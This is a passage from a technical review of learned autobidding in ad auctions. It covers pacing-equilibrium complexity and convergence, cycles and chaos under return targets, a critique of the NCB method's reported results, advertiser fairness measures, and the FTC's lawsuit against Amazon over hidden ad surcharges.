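A pacing equilibrium always exists, but finding one can be hard. Chen, Kroer and Kumar proved in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Conitzer and colleagues showed that finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue or welfare is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for that either.

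The problem remains PPAD-hard even if a rougher answer is accepted. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) relaxes the third condition so that an agent must bid its full value only if it spends less than a fraction 1 − γ of its budget. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a budget of ¥100 may hold back its bids once it spends at least ¥10. The problem is PPAD-hard for every constant γ below 1. At γ = 1 the condition disappears, and all agents could bid zero.

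These results apply to the worst case. Liu builds markets in which the bidders' multipliers behave like the gates of a logic circuit, and real markets need not look like that. Exact equilibria can be computed in a reasonable time if the number of bidders or the number of goods is fixed. But unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, no update rule can quickly reach equilibrium in every market. Anyone claiming that learned bidders converge therefore has to specify the kind of market.

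### How adjustment can go round in circles

One way to look for an equilibrium is to let each agent in turn choose its best multiplier against the others' current bids. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with six items in which this process never ends. Agent A has a budget of 60, agent B has a budget of 1,300, and agent C has no budget limit and always bids its full values.

1. All three bid in full. A spends exactly 60, but B's items would cost 1,928.
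2. B cuts its multiplier to about 0.2, which leaves it with little more than its most valuable item, at a price of 1,300.
3. B's lower bids let A win an item that B had held. A can't afford this item as well as its others, so it cuts its multiplier to about 0.49.
4. A's bid had set the price of B's most valuable item, which now falls from 1,300 to about 635. B can afford to bid in full again.
5. B takes back the item that A had gained, and A also returns to bidding in full.

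The market has an equilibrium, but the agents repeatedly fail to reach it. A platform that repeatedly retrains single-agent bidders on the latest logs risks a similar failure.

The example also shows why bidding is harder to stabilise than many other control problems. When A lowers its bids, B may win more items and have to lower its own multiplier, or B may pay less for the items it already wins and be able to raise its multiplier.

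### Conditions under which pacing settles

Balseiro and Gur's adaptive pacing method makes a small adjustment to a bidder's multiplier after each auction. If every bidder uses it, the multipliers converge to an equilibrium, provided that expected spending satisfies strong monotonicity. Roughly, when the multipliers move away from equilibrium, the combined changes in spending must be large enough to push them back. The result also assumes that values are independent over time and between bidders, and it gives little indication of which real markets meet the monotonicity condition.

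Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, give a condition with a clearer economic meaning, which they call own-spend dominance. A small percentage change in an agent's multiplier must change its spending by more than the sum of the absolute changes caused by the same percentage change in each rival's multiplier. For example, suppose a 1% rise in agent A's multiplier increases A's spending by ¥10, while a 1% rise in one rival's multiplier increases A's spending by ¥4 and a 1% rise in another's reduces it by ¥3. The condition holds for A because 10 is greater than 4 + 3.

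There is a simpler way to state it. Let S be the agent's spending, J the effect of its own multiplier, C the sum of its rivals' positive effects and D the size of their negative effects, all per unit of proportional change. If every bidder raises its bids by 1%, the same bidders win and every price rises by 1%, so

J + C − D = S.

Own-spend dominance requires J > C + D. Substituting J = S − C + D gives S > 2C, so the rivals' positive effects must total less than half of the agent's spending.

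A rival's effect on the agent's spending is positive when its higher bids mostly raise the agent's prices and take few impressions away. Suppose an agent bids ¥10 for every impression and its only rival bids ¥2. If the rival bids 10% more, the agent wins the same impressions and pays 10% more, but raising its own bid by 10% does not change what it wins or pays. The agent's spending depends entirely on the rival's bid, so the condition fails. The condition is easier to meet when the bids are close, because a rival that raises its bids then also wins impressions from the agent.

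If own-spend dominance holds whenever an agent spends exactly its budget, there is only one equilibrium, and repeated best responses converge to it. If the condition holds across the whole range of possible multipliers, small adjustments after each auction also converge. This second result assumes that impressions come independently from a fixed distribution and that the adjustments shrink towards zero. A live system that must follow changes in traffic can't let its adjustments shrink forever.

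Afiouni and Kroer apply the condition to a model where each bidder's values vary randomly between impressions. With a moderate amount of variation, the condition holds if no bidder ever wins more than about 86% of the impressions of any type. When every type of impression has many comparable rivals, each round of best responses roughly halves the largest error in the multipliers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Having many advertisers in total is not enough, because one of them may still dominate a niche that interests nobody else.

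Under first-price rules, own-spend dominance holds automatically, because a rival's higher bid can only take impressions away. Such a market has a single pacing equilibrium, but its agents shade their bids only to stay within their budgets. A first-price bidder that cares about profit would shade them further. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) let profit-seeking bidders choose their multipliers freely and show that there may be no equilibrium in fixed multipliers, even with two bidders and two items. A higher multiplier can win a contested item, but it also raises the price of every item the bidder was already winning. So whether a stable outcome exists depends on the agents' goals as well as the auction rule.

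These theorems support claims about equilibrium and, for some simple controllers, about stability in use. None covers policies like those of DCMAB or MAAB, whose neural networks adjust bids to the state of the market.

### Cycles and chaos under return targets

Many advertisers set a target return instead of relying on a budget alone. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize value while keeping total payments no higher than total value, with each agent's target already included in its values. In one example, a bidder that bids its true values wins items worth 8 for a payment of 7. Raising every bid by a sixth wins it another item worth 7 at a price of 8, bringing both total value and total payment to 15. The bidder's best multiplier on its values is therefore above 1.

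Each agent adjusts its multiplier at a rate equal to its slack:

dm_i / dt = U_i(m),

where U_i is the value agent i wins minus what it pays, given everyone's multipliers. The multiplier rises when the agent is doing better than its target and falls when it is doing worse. Values and items stay the same throughout, so any movement comes from the agents themselves.

This process always converges with two agents, although it may have several possible end points, but with three it can cycle forever. Paes Leme and colleagues compare such markets to repressilators, gene circuits in which each gene suppresses the next. In a ring of three bidders, a higher bid from A raises B's prices and pushes B's multiplier down. This lets C's multiplier rise, which pushes A's down, eventually reversing A's original rise. In a ring of two, A's rise pushes B down, which lets A rise further, and the market can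 settle with either bidder ahead. More complicated markets can produce bids that never exactly repeat.

Agents can still meet their targets during such cycles. Averaging the equation over a period T gives a mean slack of (m_i(T) − m_i(0)) / T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as the multiplier stays within bounds. An advertiser may therefore see a good return at the end of the month even if its bids swung up and down throughout.

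*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* proves that the same kind of agents can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting multipliers grow exponentially and make long-term prediction practically impossible. For agents that adjust continuously, the proof uses a market designed to imitate a chaotic electronic circuit. For agents that adjust in steps, chaos can arise with two bidders and two items, but only if the steps are large. Two bidders that adjust continuously always converge, so a platform could restore stability in the two-bidder case by using smaller steps.

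These examples show that instability can occur, but they don't show that it is common. They also leave out budgets, which many real campaigns combine with return targets.

### Efficiency without convergence

A market can perform tolerably well even if its bids never settle. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* describes a result by Gaitonde and colleagues, which Lucier and colleagues later extended. Agents that adjust their multipliers by certain gradient-based rules together achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, whether or not the multipliers converge. Liquid welfare counts the value of an advertiser's impressions only up to what the advertiser could pay, so impressions worth ¥300 count as ¥100 if the advertiser's budget is ¥100.

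*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) proves the same guarantee of one half for pacing equilibria in a class of auctions where winners pay their own bids, so reaching equilibrium does not necessarily improve the guarantee. One half is a weak guarantee for a platform, since the learned bidders tested so far usually differ by a few percent in welfare. It also doesn't protect an individual advertiser from large swings in its results.

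### Nash Equilibrium-Constrained Bidding

Mou and colleagues' method, Nash Equilibrium-Constrained Bidding (NCB), uses a planner to search for the equilibrium with the highest social welfare instead of waiting for agents to find one.

They first replace the sharp auction rule with a smooth one. Each agent wins an impression with a probability that rises with its bid, and the price is a weighted average of its rivals' bids. Agent i's cost C_i then rises smoothly with its own multiplier, and so does the value it wins. Its best response is to raise the multiplier until it either exhausts its budget B_i or reaches the cap A:

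C_i(m_i) = min(B_i, C_i(A)).

This equation replaces a search over all possible deviations with one condition per agent. The minimum has a sharp corner, which is awkward for gradient methods, so Mou and colleagues use a smooth substitute called the Fischer–Burmeister function:

h_i = x + y − √(x² + y² + ε), with x = B_i − C_i and y = A − m_i.

Here x is the unspent budget, y is the distance to the cap, and ε is a tiny number. Ignoring ε, h_i is zero exactly when at least one of x and y is zero and neither is negative. If the agent has spent everything and is 3 below the cap, h_i = 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. If it is still 3 below the cap but has 4 left to spend, h_i = 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If it has instead overspent by 4, h_i = −4 + 3 − 5 = −6.

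The planner then works with the function

L = Σ (R_i + λ_i h_i) − (ρ / 2) Σ h_i²,

where R_i is the value agent i wins, λ_i is an adjustable price on breaking agent i's condition, and ρ is a fixed penalty. It alternates between two updates:

1. Move all the multipliers in the direction that increases L, and repeat until L stops rising.
2. Change each λ_i to λ_i − ηh_i, where η is a small step size.

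If an agent has money left, with h_i = 2, λ_i = 0 and η = 0.1, its λ_i becomes −0.2. Leaving money unspent now lowers L, so the next round pushes the agent to spend more. The published algorithm stops when every agent's cost is close to its budget. Taken literally, it would never stop if an agent reached the cap with money left, even though the equilibrium condition allows an agent to do so.

The method is practical at scale because it calculates certain totals once per impression and reuses them for every agent. The work per update then grows with the number of agents times the number of impressions. For 1,000 agents and 70,000 impressions, that product is 70 million, while comparing every pair of agents on every impression would take about 70 billion operations.

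### What the convergence proof assumes

Mou and colleagues prove that their planner converges if ρ is large enough and each agent's multiplier affects its own cost more than all its rivals' multipliers combined do. They argue that the second condition is plausible because advertisers usually compete with only a few others. This condition closely resembles own-spend dominance but measures absolute rather than proportional changes. It can therefore fail in the same way when an advertiser wins by a wide margin.

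If this assumption held for every combination of multipliers, the market would have only one equilibrium. If there were two, the agent whose multiplier differs most between them would spend more at its higher multiplier, because its own change raises its spending by more than its rivals' changes can reduce it. But its lower multiplier is below the cap, so it already spends its whole budget there and would have to overspend in the other equilibrium, which is impossible.

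The proof therefore doesn't cover markets where choosing between equilibria matters. Mou and colleagues' example, with three agents and ten impressions, has two equilibria, so it must violate the assumption somewhere.

| | Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers of agents 1, 2 and 3 | 0.664, 1.290, 0.361 | 1.015, 0.856, 0.262 |
| Value won by agents 1, 2 and 3 | 16.7, 17.8, 2.0 | 20.6, 14.7, 3.0 |
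| Social welfare | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Platform revenue | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Every agent spends its whole budget in both equilibria, so revenue is the same, but welfare is 5.2% higher in the second. Much of the difference comes from one impression that is worth 4.9 to agent 1 and 2.6 to agent 2. In the first equilibrium, agent 2 wins it 58% of the time because of its high multiplier. In the second, agent 1 almost always wins it.

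Even when the planner converges, it is only guaranteed to reach a point where no small change that keeps the agents in equilibrium would raise welfare. The first equilibrium in the example could be such a point. The proof also does not cover the neural network that sets the bids in practice.

### The test with a thousand agents

In their AuctionNet test with 1,000 agents, Mou and colleagues compared NCB with USCB (a single-agent method), MAAB, DCMAB and an earlier equilibrium-selection method that looks for high-welfare equilibria. They measured exploitability as the largest gain any agent could make by changing its multiplier, divided by the total welfare of all agents. They ran each method with ten random seeds, and the table shows the means and standard deviations.

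| Method | Social welfare | Exploitability | Compliance rate | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCB | 4,723 ± 42 | 0.166 ± 0.002 | – | 5,130 ± 152 |
| MAAB | 4,880 ± 96 | 0.157 ± 0.002 | – | 4,855 ± 237 |
| DCMAB | 4,762 ± 105 | 0.138 ± 0.004 | – | 5,009 ± 436 |
| Equilibrium selection | 4,836 ± 85 | 0.145 ± 0.002 | – | 5,110 ± 226 |
| NCB, ρ = 10 | 5,572 ± 64 | 0.140 ± 0.004 | 66.18% | 4,670 ± 264 |
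| NCB, ρ = 20 | 5,303 ± 36 | 0.134 ± 0.004 | 71.35% | 4,943 ± 145 |
| NCB, ρ = 50 | 4,980 ± 52 | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 76.71% | 5,291 ± 184 |
| NCB, ρ = 80 | 4,832 ± 47 | 0.063 ± 0.014 | 78.25% | 5,327 ± 269 |
| NCB, ρ = 100 | 4,693 ± 64 | 0.052 ± 0.008 | 80.14% | 5,479 ± 239 |

Mou and colleagues write that NCB has lower exploitability and higher welfare than all the other methods for ρ between 10 and 50. This is wrong at ρ = 10, where NCB's exploitability is 0.140 and DCMAB's is 0.138. At ρ = 20, NCB's lead over DCMAB is only about one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from chance with ten runs.

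NCB's higher welfare also makes its exploitability look lower, because the measure divides by welfare. Multiplying average exploitability by average welfare gives a largest possible gain of about 660 for DCMAB, 780 for NCB at ρ = 10 and 710 for NCB at ρ = 20. NCB beats DCMAB both with and without the division only from ρ = 50, where its gain is about 490. The results at ρ = 50 are the best evidence for the method. Its welfare there is 2% higher than that of MAAB, the best of the other methods, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 3.5%, and its average platform revenue is higher than any other method's.

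The much larger welfare gain at ρ = 10 has a different explanation from the gain in the three-agent example, where both equilibria exhausted every budget and produced the same revenue. In the large test, the setting with the highest welfare has the lowest revenue, 9% below USCB's. This suggests that the planner raised welfare partly by letting some agents hold back for others, much as a shared reward does, and not by finding a better equilibrium. As ρ rises, revenue increases by 17% and welfare falls by 16%, which leaves welfare slightly below USCB's.

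The strong effect of ρ is a sign that the planner or the network does not fully satisfy the equilibrium condition. If the updates to λ ran to convergence, they would enforce the condition at any ρ large enough for the method to work, and raising ρ further would not systematically change welfare.

### What the exploitability figures measure

The exploitability of 0.138 is a share of the combined winnings of all 1,000 agents. An average agent wins a thousandth of that total, so some agent could apparently gain 138 times an average agent's winnings by changing its multiplier. Even NCB's lowest score, 0.052, corresponds to 52 times the average.

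The formula as printed may explain these large gains, because it places no budget limit on the deviating agent. The agent can bid as high as possible and win impressions it could not afford, so even a perfect equilibrium would get a high exploitability score. In the first equilibrium of the three-agent example, agent 3 wins a value of 2.0, but all ten impressions together are worth 26.5 to it. If the cap on multipliers were high enough for agent 3 to win them all, its gain under the formula would be 24.5, or 67% of total welfare. The correct exploitability is zero, because agent 3 has no money left to spend.

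Mou and colleagues may have enforced the budget in their code but left it out of the formula. If so, at least one advertiser must have had enough money to buy a further 14% of all the value in a market of 1,000 agents, which would require very unequal budgets. If they did not enforce it, a lower score could partly reflect higher bids from rivals, which leave a deviating agent less to win. NCB's rising revenue at higher ρ would fit this explanation too.

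The compliance rate is also hard to interpret. Mou and colleagues define it as the proportion of runs that satisfy the equilibrium condition within a tolerance of 5%. Ten runs could only give a multiple of 10%, not the reported 66.18%. The figures would fit if the rate were instead the proportion of all 10,000 agent results (1,000 agents in each of ten runs). If so, a fifth of agents still missed the condition at the strictest setting. The other methods have no published compliance rates, so it is unclear whether they did worse.

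The methods differ consistently on the published measure. DCMAB scored 17% lower than the single-agent method, and the small standard deviations suggest that the results are repeatable. Whether the lower score means that DCMAB's agents were closer to equilibrium depends on how the researchers treated budgets.

### Steadiness after deployment

There is much less evidence from live markets. Mou and colleagues tested NCB only in a simulator. The live results for MAAB are five-day totals. Guan and colleagues' two-week test of MACG offers stronger evidence of stability, because its daily score stayed fairly level. But total results can stay level while individual bids move in cycles, as the theory of return targets shows.

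Both tests also covered only part of the traffic, so most rivals kept their old bidders. Bids might behave differently if every advertiser used the new bidder, as GAVE's fall in PlatformBid's simulations suggests. To measure stability directly, a platform would have to record multipliers over several weeks of widespread use and check whether they settle again after a disturbance, such as a sudden change in some advertisers' budgets.

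## Fairness: who gains and who loses under learned bidding

Bidding can settle into an equilibrium that is better for advertisers in total but worse for one of them. In the three-agent example from Mou and colleagues, one equilibrium has 5.2% more social welfare than the other but 17% less value for agent 2. Every agent makes its best response in both equilibria, so agent 2's lower value isn't the result of a badly trained bidder.

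### Five meanings of fairness

- Same rules for all: two advertisers with the same ads, values and budgets get the same bids and pay by the same formula.
- No loss from taking part: no advertiser does worse than it would by bidding for itself.
- Value before budget: impressions go to the advertisers who value them most, not to those with the most money.
- A floor: the worst-off advertiser gets as much as possible.
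- Envy-freeness: no advertiser would rather have another's impressions at the price the other paid.

Jin and colleagues write that Taobao treats its advertisers equally. This is true of its auction rule but not quite true of DCMAB's bidding. DCMAB groups merchants by past sales and trains a separate actor for each group, so two merchants with identical ads and budgets can get different bid adjustments because one has sold more.

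Chen and colleagues proved that their agency's clients lose nothing from hybrid coordinated pacing in the long run, but the proof assumes that outside bidders don't react. For auto-bidders more generally, *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) shows that any limit on a bidder's loss relative to the efficient allocation implies a guaranteed minimum for that bidder. Most other guarantees cover only the total across bidders, which can be high even when one advertiser wins nothing.

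Budgets complicate envy-freeness, since an advertiser with ¥100 will envy one with ¥1,000. Economists usually ask instead whether an advertiser would prefer another set of impressions it could afford. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) points out that some ad markets pass this test. When advertisers bid in first-price auctions to get the most value from a fixed budget, a pacing equilibrium is the same as a competitive equilibrium, in which every advertiser buys the best value per yuan at the going prices. According to the paper, there is no consensus on whether first-price or second-price pacing equilibria are fairer.

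### Two ways to put a number on it

Jain's index measures how equally n advertisers share a total. If advertiser i wins x_i, the index is

J = (Σ x_i)² / (n Σ x_i²).

The fairness index is 1 when all advertisers win the same amount and 1/n when one of n advertisers wins everything. It does not depend on the total, so three advertisers who win ¥1 each get the same score as three who win ¥100 each.

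α-fair welfare combines the total and its distribution in one figure:

W_α = Σ x_i^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ ln x_i when α = 1.

Here α sets the aversion to inequality and is unrelated to the charge on spending in the bidding formulas. At α = 0, W is the ordinary sum. As α rises, gains to poorer advertisers count for more, and in the limit W depends only on the poorest advertiser. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the formula to agents' expected returns, with the designer choosing α.

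Suppose a platform has ten impressions, each worth ¥10 to A and ¥2 to B, and can divide them in any proportion. The table shows the division that maximizes W for each α.

| α | Impressions to A and B | Value to A | Value to B | Total value | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | ¥100 | ¥0 | ¥100 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 and 1.7 | ¥83.3 | ¥3.3 | ¥86.7 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | ¥50 | ¥10 | ¥60 | 0.69 |
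| 2 | 3.1 and 6.9 | ¥30.9 | ¥13.8 | ¥44.7 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 1.7 and 8.3 | ¥16.7 | ¥16.7 | ¥33.3 | 1.00 |

Equalizing winnings here reduces the total value by two-thirds, because the platform has to give most of the impressions to the advertiser who values them least. Applying the value-before-budget standard leads to the top row, while applying the floor leads to the bottom one.

The first-price pacing equilibrium would also produce the middle row (α = 1) if A and B had equal budgets. That equilibrium maximizes Σ B_i ln x_i, where B_i is advertiser i's budget, so if A's budget were three times B's, A would get 7.5 of the ten impressions. Many people would call that fair too, since A pays three times as much.

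### Who won on Taobao

Papers on multi-agent bidding rarely measure fairness. Jin et al., Wen et al. and Mou et al. report totals such as merchants' sales, social welfare and platform revenue, but no fairness index. Guan et al. come closer by giving extra weight in training to whichever of their three groups does worst.

Jin and colleagues do publish each merchant group's sales, which is enough to calculate Jain's index. For DCMAB with self-interested reward, it is

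(1,590 + 4,763 + 11,845)² / (3 × (1,590² + 4,763² + 11,845²)) = 0.67.

The table gives the index for this and four other cases. It also gives the geometric mean of the groups' sales, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as α-fair welfare at α = 1.

| Bidding | Total sales (¥) | Jain's index, average sales | Jain's index, typical run | Geometric mean (¥) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual bids | 5,347 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 933 |
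| DDPG, self-interested reward | 16,359 | 0.78 | about 0.65 | 4,217 |
| DCMAB, self-interested reward | 18,199 | 0.67 | about 0.66 | 4,476 |
| DCMAB, shared reward for groups 1 and 2, manual bids for group 3 | 14,569 | 0.90 | about 0.90 | 4,613 |
| DCMAB, shared reward for all | 19,501 | 0.41 | about 0.40 | 2,442 |

Full cooperation produced the highest total sales and the least equal division, with group 3 taking 90%. Leaving the strongest group on manual bids produced the most equal division, but total sales were a quarter lower than under full cooperation.

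Averaging across training runs mostly explains why DDPG appears to share sales more equally than DCMAB. If one run gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, their average sales are equal and the index is 1, although each run scores 0.5. DDPG's four runs differed in this way. A rough estimate of the index within a single run, based on the published standard deviations, puts the two methods about level. The single-run index matters more to merchants because a platform deploys one trained policy, not the average of four.

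### Why equal shares are a poor yardstick

Jin and colleagues grouped merchants by past sales, which put the best sellers in one group, so the groups were unequal before any agent learned anything. A merchant who sells phones will also take in more yuan than one who sells socks, even if both get the impressions they want. To bring the index up to 1, the platform would have to withhold impressions from strong sellers, as in the bottom row of the ten-impression example.

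Comparing each group with its own result under manual bids removes some of this effect.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Jain's index of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5.8 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| DCMAB, self-interested reward | 6.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| DCMAB, shared reward | 5.1 | 0.85 | 4.1 | 0.77 |

On this index, DCMAB with self-interested reward now looks fairest. Shared reward scores slightly higher than DDPG, even though DDPG leaves every group better off than under manual bidding and shared reward leaves group 2 worse off. Because an index of this kind can hide an advertiser's loss, the no-loss standard has to be checked for each advertiser.

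Jin and colleagues test whether DCMAB is a Pareto improvement over other algorithms, meaning that some groups gain and none lose, and find that it is for every method except DDPG. Switching from self-interested to shared reward would fail the same test, since groups 1 and 2 both sell less. The researchers accept that redirecting impressions to raise the total will harm some agents.

Wen and colleagues worry more that full cooperation may sacrifice some advertisers, which they consider unhealthy for an ad platform in the long run. Their live results are reassuring at the group level. Jain's fairness index across the clicks, purchases and carts groups was 0.895 with self-interested reward and 0.896 with MAAB, because every group gained by a similar percentage.

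None of these figures shows how results varied within a group. Three numbers summarize the results for the 294,768 merchants in Jin and colleagues' data, so a group's sales could rise while most of its members lost sales. A platform could check this from its account records, but neither team published such a breakdown.

### Why a central critic doesn't make bidding fair

A critic's training error depends only on how well it predicts reward. If agent 1's expected reward over the day is 100 and agent 2's is 25, a critic that predicts 100 and 25 is perfectly accurate, even if that division is unfair. Fairness therefore has to come from the reward, a constraint on the policies, or the auction rule.

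Changing the reward is the most direct route. Cooperative training normally maximizes the sum of the agents' expected returns, J_1 + … + J_n. A fair version maximizes W_α of those returns instead. By the chain rule, the direction in which to adjust agent i's parameters θ_i is then

∇_θi W = Σ_k J_k^(−α) ∇_θi J_k.

Training weights each agent's gradient by J_k^(−α), the derivative of the welfare function, so agents with low returns have more influence on the updates.

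For the agents with returns of 100 and 25, suppose a small policy change that makes agent 1 bid higher would raise its return by 3 and lower agent 2's by 1.

| Objective | Effect of the change | Agent 1 learns to bid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own return | +3 | Higher |
| Sum of returns (α = 0) | 3 − 1 = +2 | Higher |
| α = 0.5 | 3/10 − 1/5 = +0.1 | Higher |
| α = 1 | 3/100 − 1/25 = −0.01 | Lower |
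| α = 2 | 3/10,000 − 1/625 = −0.0013 | Lower |

The switch happens at α ≈ 0.79. Agent 1 is four times as well off as agent 2, so at that α a loss to agent 2 counts 4^α = 3 times as much as an equal gain to agent 1.

The effect on agent 2 is essential to the calculation. If the update included only agent 1's own return, the weight would change 3 into 3/100, which is still positive, and agent 1 would still learn to bid higher, only more slowly. The training system must therefore estimate how one agent's bid changes another's return. Central critics can do this. In DCMAB, agent 2's critic takes agent 1's action as an input, so the system can calculate how agent 2's predicted return changes with agent 1's bid. The update for actor μ_i would become

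∇_θi μ_i(o_i) · Σ_k J_k^(−α) ∇_ai Q_k(x, a_1, …, a_n).

An independent learner's critic has no input for rivals' bids, so it offers no such derivative. Bidding itself would work as before.

The welfare function has to apply to returns over the whole campaign, because a single-slot auction has only one winner and so its outcome, judged alone, is always as unequal as possible. An advertiser that has won nothing is also a problem, because its weight is infinite. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems by calculating the weights from each agent's expected return at the start of the episode and adding a small constant to keep them finite.

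### Methods that already do this

Researchers have built several fair multi-agent methods for other fields. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) introduces FEN, in which each agent compares its own reward so far with the average. A high-level policy in each agent then decides whether to pursue its own reward or do something else for a while. The agents can estimate the average by exchanging figures with their neighbours, so FEN needs no central controller.

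Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that FEN implicitly assumes equal access to resources. Advertisers with different budgets don't have equal access. Zimmer and colleagues add that FEN's measure of fairness, the standard deviation of winnings divided by their mean, doesn't measure efficiency. Jain's index has the same weakness, because it equals 1 / (1 + that ratio squared).

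Their own method, SOTO, maximizes a welfare function directly. Each agent has two policies. A self-oriented policy learns to raise the agent's own return and passes its recommendation to a team-oriented policy, which learns to raise welfare. SOTO can use either α-fair welfare or generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Gini welfare among the popular measures, along with the minimum return and the product of returns.

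Zimmer and colleagues define fairness in SOTO over users instead of agents. This would suit ad platforms, because a designer could judge a bidder that serves a thousand merchants by each merchant's results. However, their derivation assumes that each user's result depends on one agent, whereas a merchant's result in an auction depends on every bidder.

Xu and colleagues update the agents one at a time, with each update accounting for the changes already made to the other agents. They prove that α-fair welfare never falls between rounds and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium differs from that of the usual bidding game because all the agents share the fair objective. No agent can raise welfare by changing its policy alone, but an advertiser might still win more by switching to a selfish bidder. The theory assumes finite sets of states and actions, and the tests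 used games about shared resources, not auctions.

That temptation to switch is a known weakness. *Learning to Contest* (2026) argues that fair-welfare objectives, including those of FEN and SOTO, create a surplus that free-riding agents can take. Advertisers could also exploit the formula by opening extra accounts. In the ten-impression example with α = 1, if B opens a second account, the formula divides the impressions equally among three accounts. B's total value rises from ¥10 to ¥13.3, while A's falls from ¥50 to ¥33.3. Weighting each account by its budget would remove this gain, because splitting a budget between two accounts would not increase their combined weight.

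As of December 2026, no published study appears to train ad auto-bidders with FEN, SOTO or an α-fair reward. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) left the learning of fairness-aware bidding in repeated auctions to future work.

The nearest recent evidence comes from wireless networks. Zan and Schwarz (2026), in *Cooperative Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fair RIS Allocation*, study base stations that bid for panels which reflect radio signals towards users. The auctioneer calculates a fairness weight for each station from how well its users are served:

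weight = (station's service quality)^γ / (sum of all stations' quality^γ) × number of stations.

If two stations have quality 3 and 1, γ = 1 gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and γ = 2 gives 1.8 and 0.2. The weight multiplies the penalties in each station's reward, so a station that already does well has more reason to hold back. In simulations, this weighting substantially improved service for the worst-served users, while total throughput stayed competitive with the alternatives.

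The study shows that a fairness term can work when agents learn to bid in an auction, but not that advertisers would accept one. Helping the weakest cell makes sense in a network, whereas an ad platform that applied the same formula would put merchants at a disadvantage for being successful.

### Fairness in the auction rule

A platform can also change the auction rather than the bidders. *Fair Equilibria in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2021) divides advertisers into a majority and a minority group and requires that neither group envy the other's ad slots by more than a chosen amount. It measures envy by the slots' value and ignores prices, because advertisers don't see one another's payments. The rule reduces welfare somewhat, and the platform can partly compensate advertisers by returning some of the GSP payments.

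The paper also considers learning bidders. If their average regret shrinks to zero and they never bid above their values, their joint behaviour converges to a kind of equilibrium with a welfare guarantee. Unlike a fair reward, this approach still applies when an advertiser brings its own bidder. But it protects groups, so one member can still do badly.

### The platform as seller and trainer

When a platform trains the bidders, it chooses the objective for both sides of the ad auction. Jin and colleagues present higher sales as a shared interest, because they mean that shoppers find what they want and bring the platform more ad revenue later.

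The platform's interests can conflict with an advertiser's because the platform gains from higher payments even when they bring the advertiser nothing. Wen and colleagues' bidding bars reward these higher payments during training. The advertiser sees its spending and results but not the reward used to train its bidder, so it can't tell whether a high bid reflects a promising shopper or the platform's revenue target.

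An outside bidding firm avoids this conflict but lacks the platform's data on rivals, and the platform still sets the prices. A current lawsuit concerns that power over prices.

### The case against Amazon

On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and 22 states sued Amazon over its ad auctions. The FTC summarised its allegations in *FTC, States Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme* (2026), and Amazon disputes them. The case is before a federal court in Washington state.

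According to the FTC, Amazon told advertisers that a winner would pay one cent more than the next highest bid, then added a hidden surcharge known internally as a "soft reserve price". The winner paid this price if its bid was at least that high, and otherwise paid its full bid. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* gives the alleged starting dates as 2018 for one type of ad, mid-2019 for Sponsored Products (the main type), and 2023 for display ads.

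An advertiser that bids $10 and would need only $6 to win pays $8 under a soft reserve of $8, and its full $10 bid under a soft reserve of $12. The FTC alleges that Sponsored Products advertisers paid their own bid 30–40% of the time in 2021, 70% in 2022 and about 80% in 2024. It also alleges that Amazon gained tens of billions of dollars in total and gave false answers to advertisers who asked about the change.

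The plaintiffs want the court to stop the practice and order Amazon to pay compensation, according to *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over deceptive advertising practices* (Axios, 2026). More details became public in early November, according to *FTC Unseals Details In Amazon Ads Auction Surcharge Suit* (Osmundson, 2026).

Amazon confirms that it uses soft reserves but denies deceiving or harming anyone. It argues that reserve prices are common in the industry, that nobody pays more than their bid, and that its campaign tools have described the bid as a maximum since 2018. It also argues that better matching of ads to shoppers let relevant ads win with low bids, so prices no longer reflected what a placement was worth. By its figures, the inflation-adjusted average cost per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and conversion rates rose 24% from 2021 to 2025.

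Amazon also estimates that advertisers saved over $8 billion compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone, but the comparison at issue is between the same relevance ranking with and without the surcharge. By Amazon's figures, average winning bids fell by 50% while the cost per click stayed flat. If the two averages are comparable, the price roughly doubled as a share of the winning bid, which fits the FTC's account.

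In its reply, Amazon says that advertisers respond to what they pay and what they sell, not to descriptions of the auction, and that many use automated tools, some of them Amazon's own, to adjust bids continually.

### When a bidder can detect a hidden surcharge

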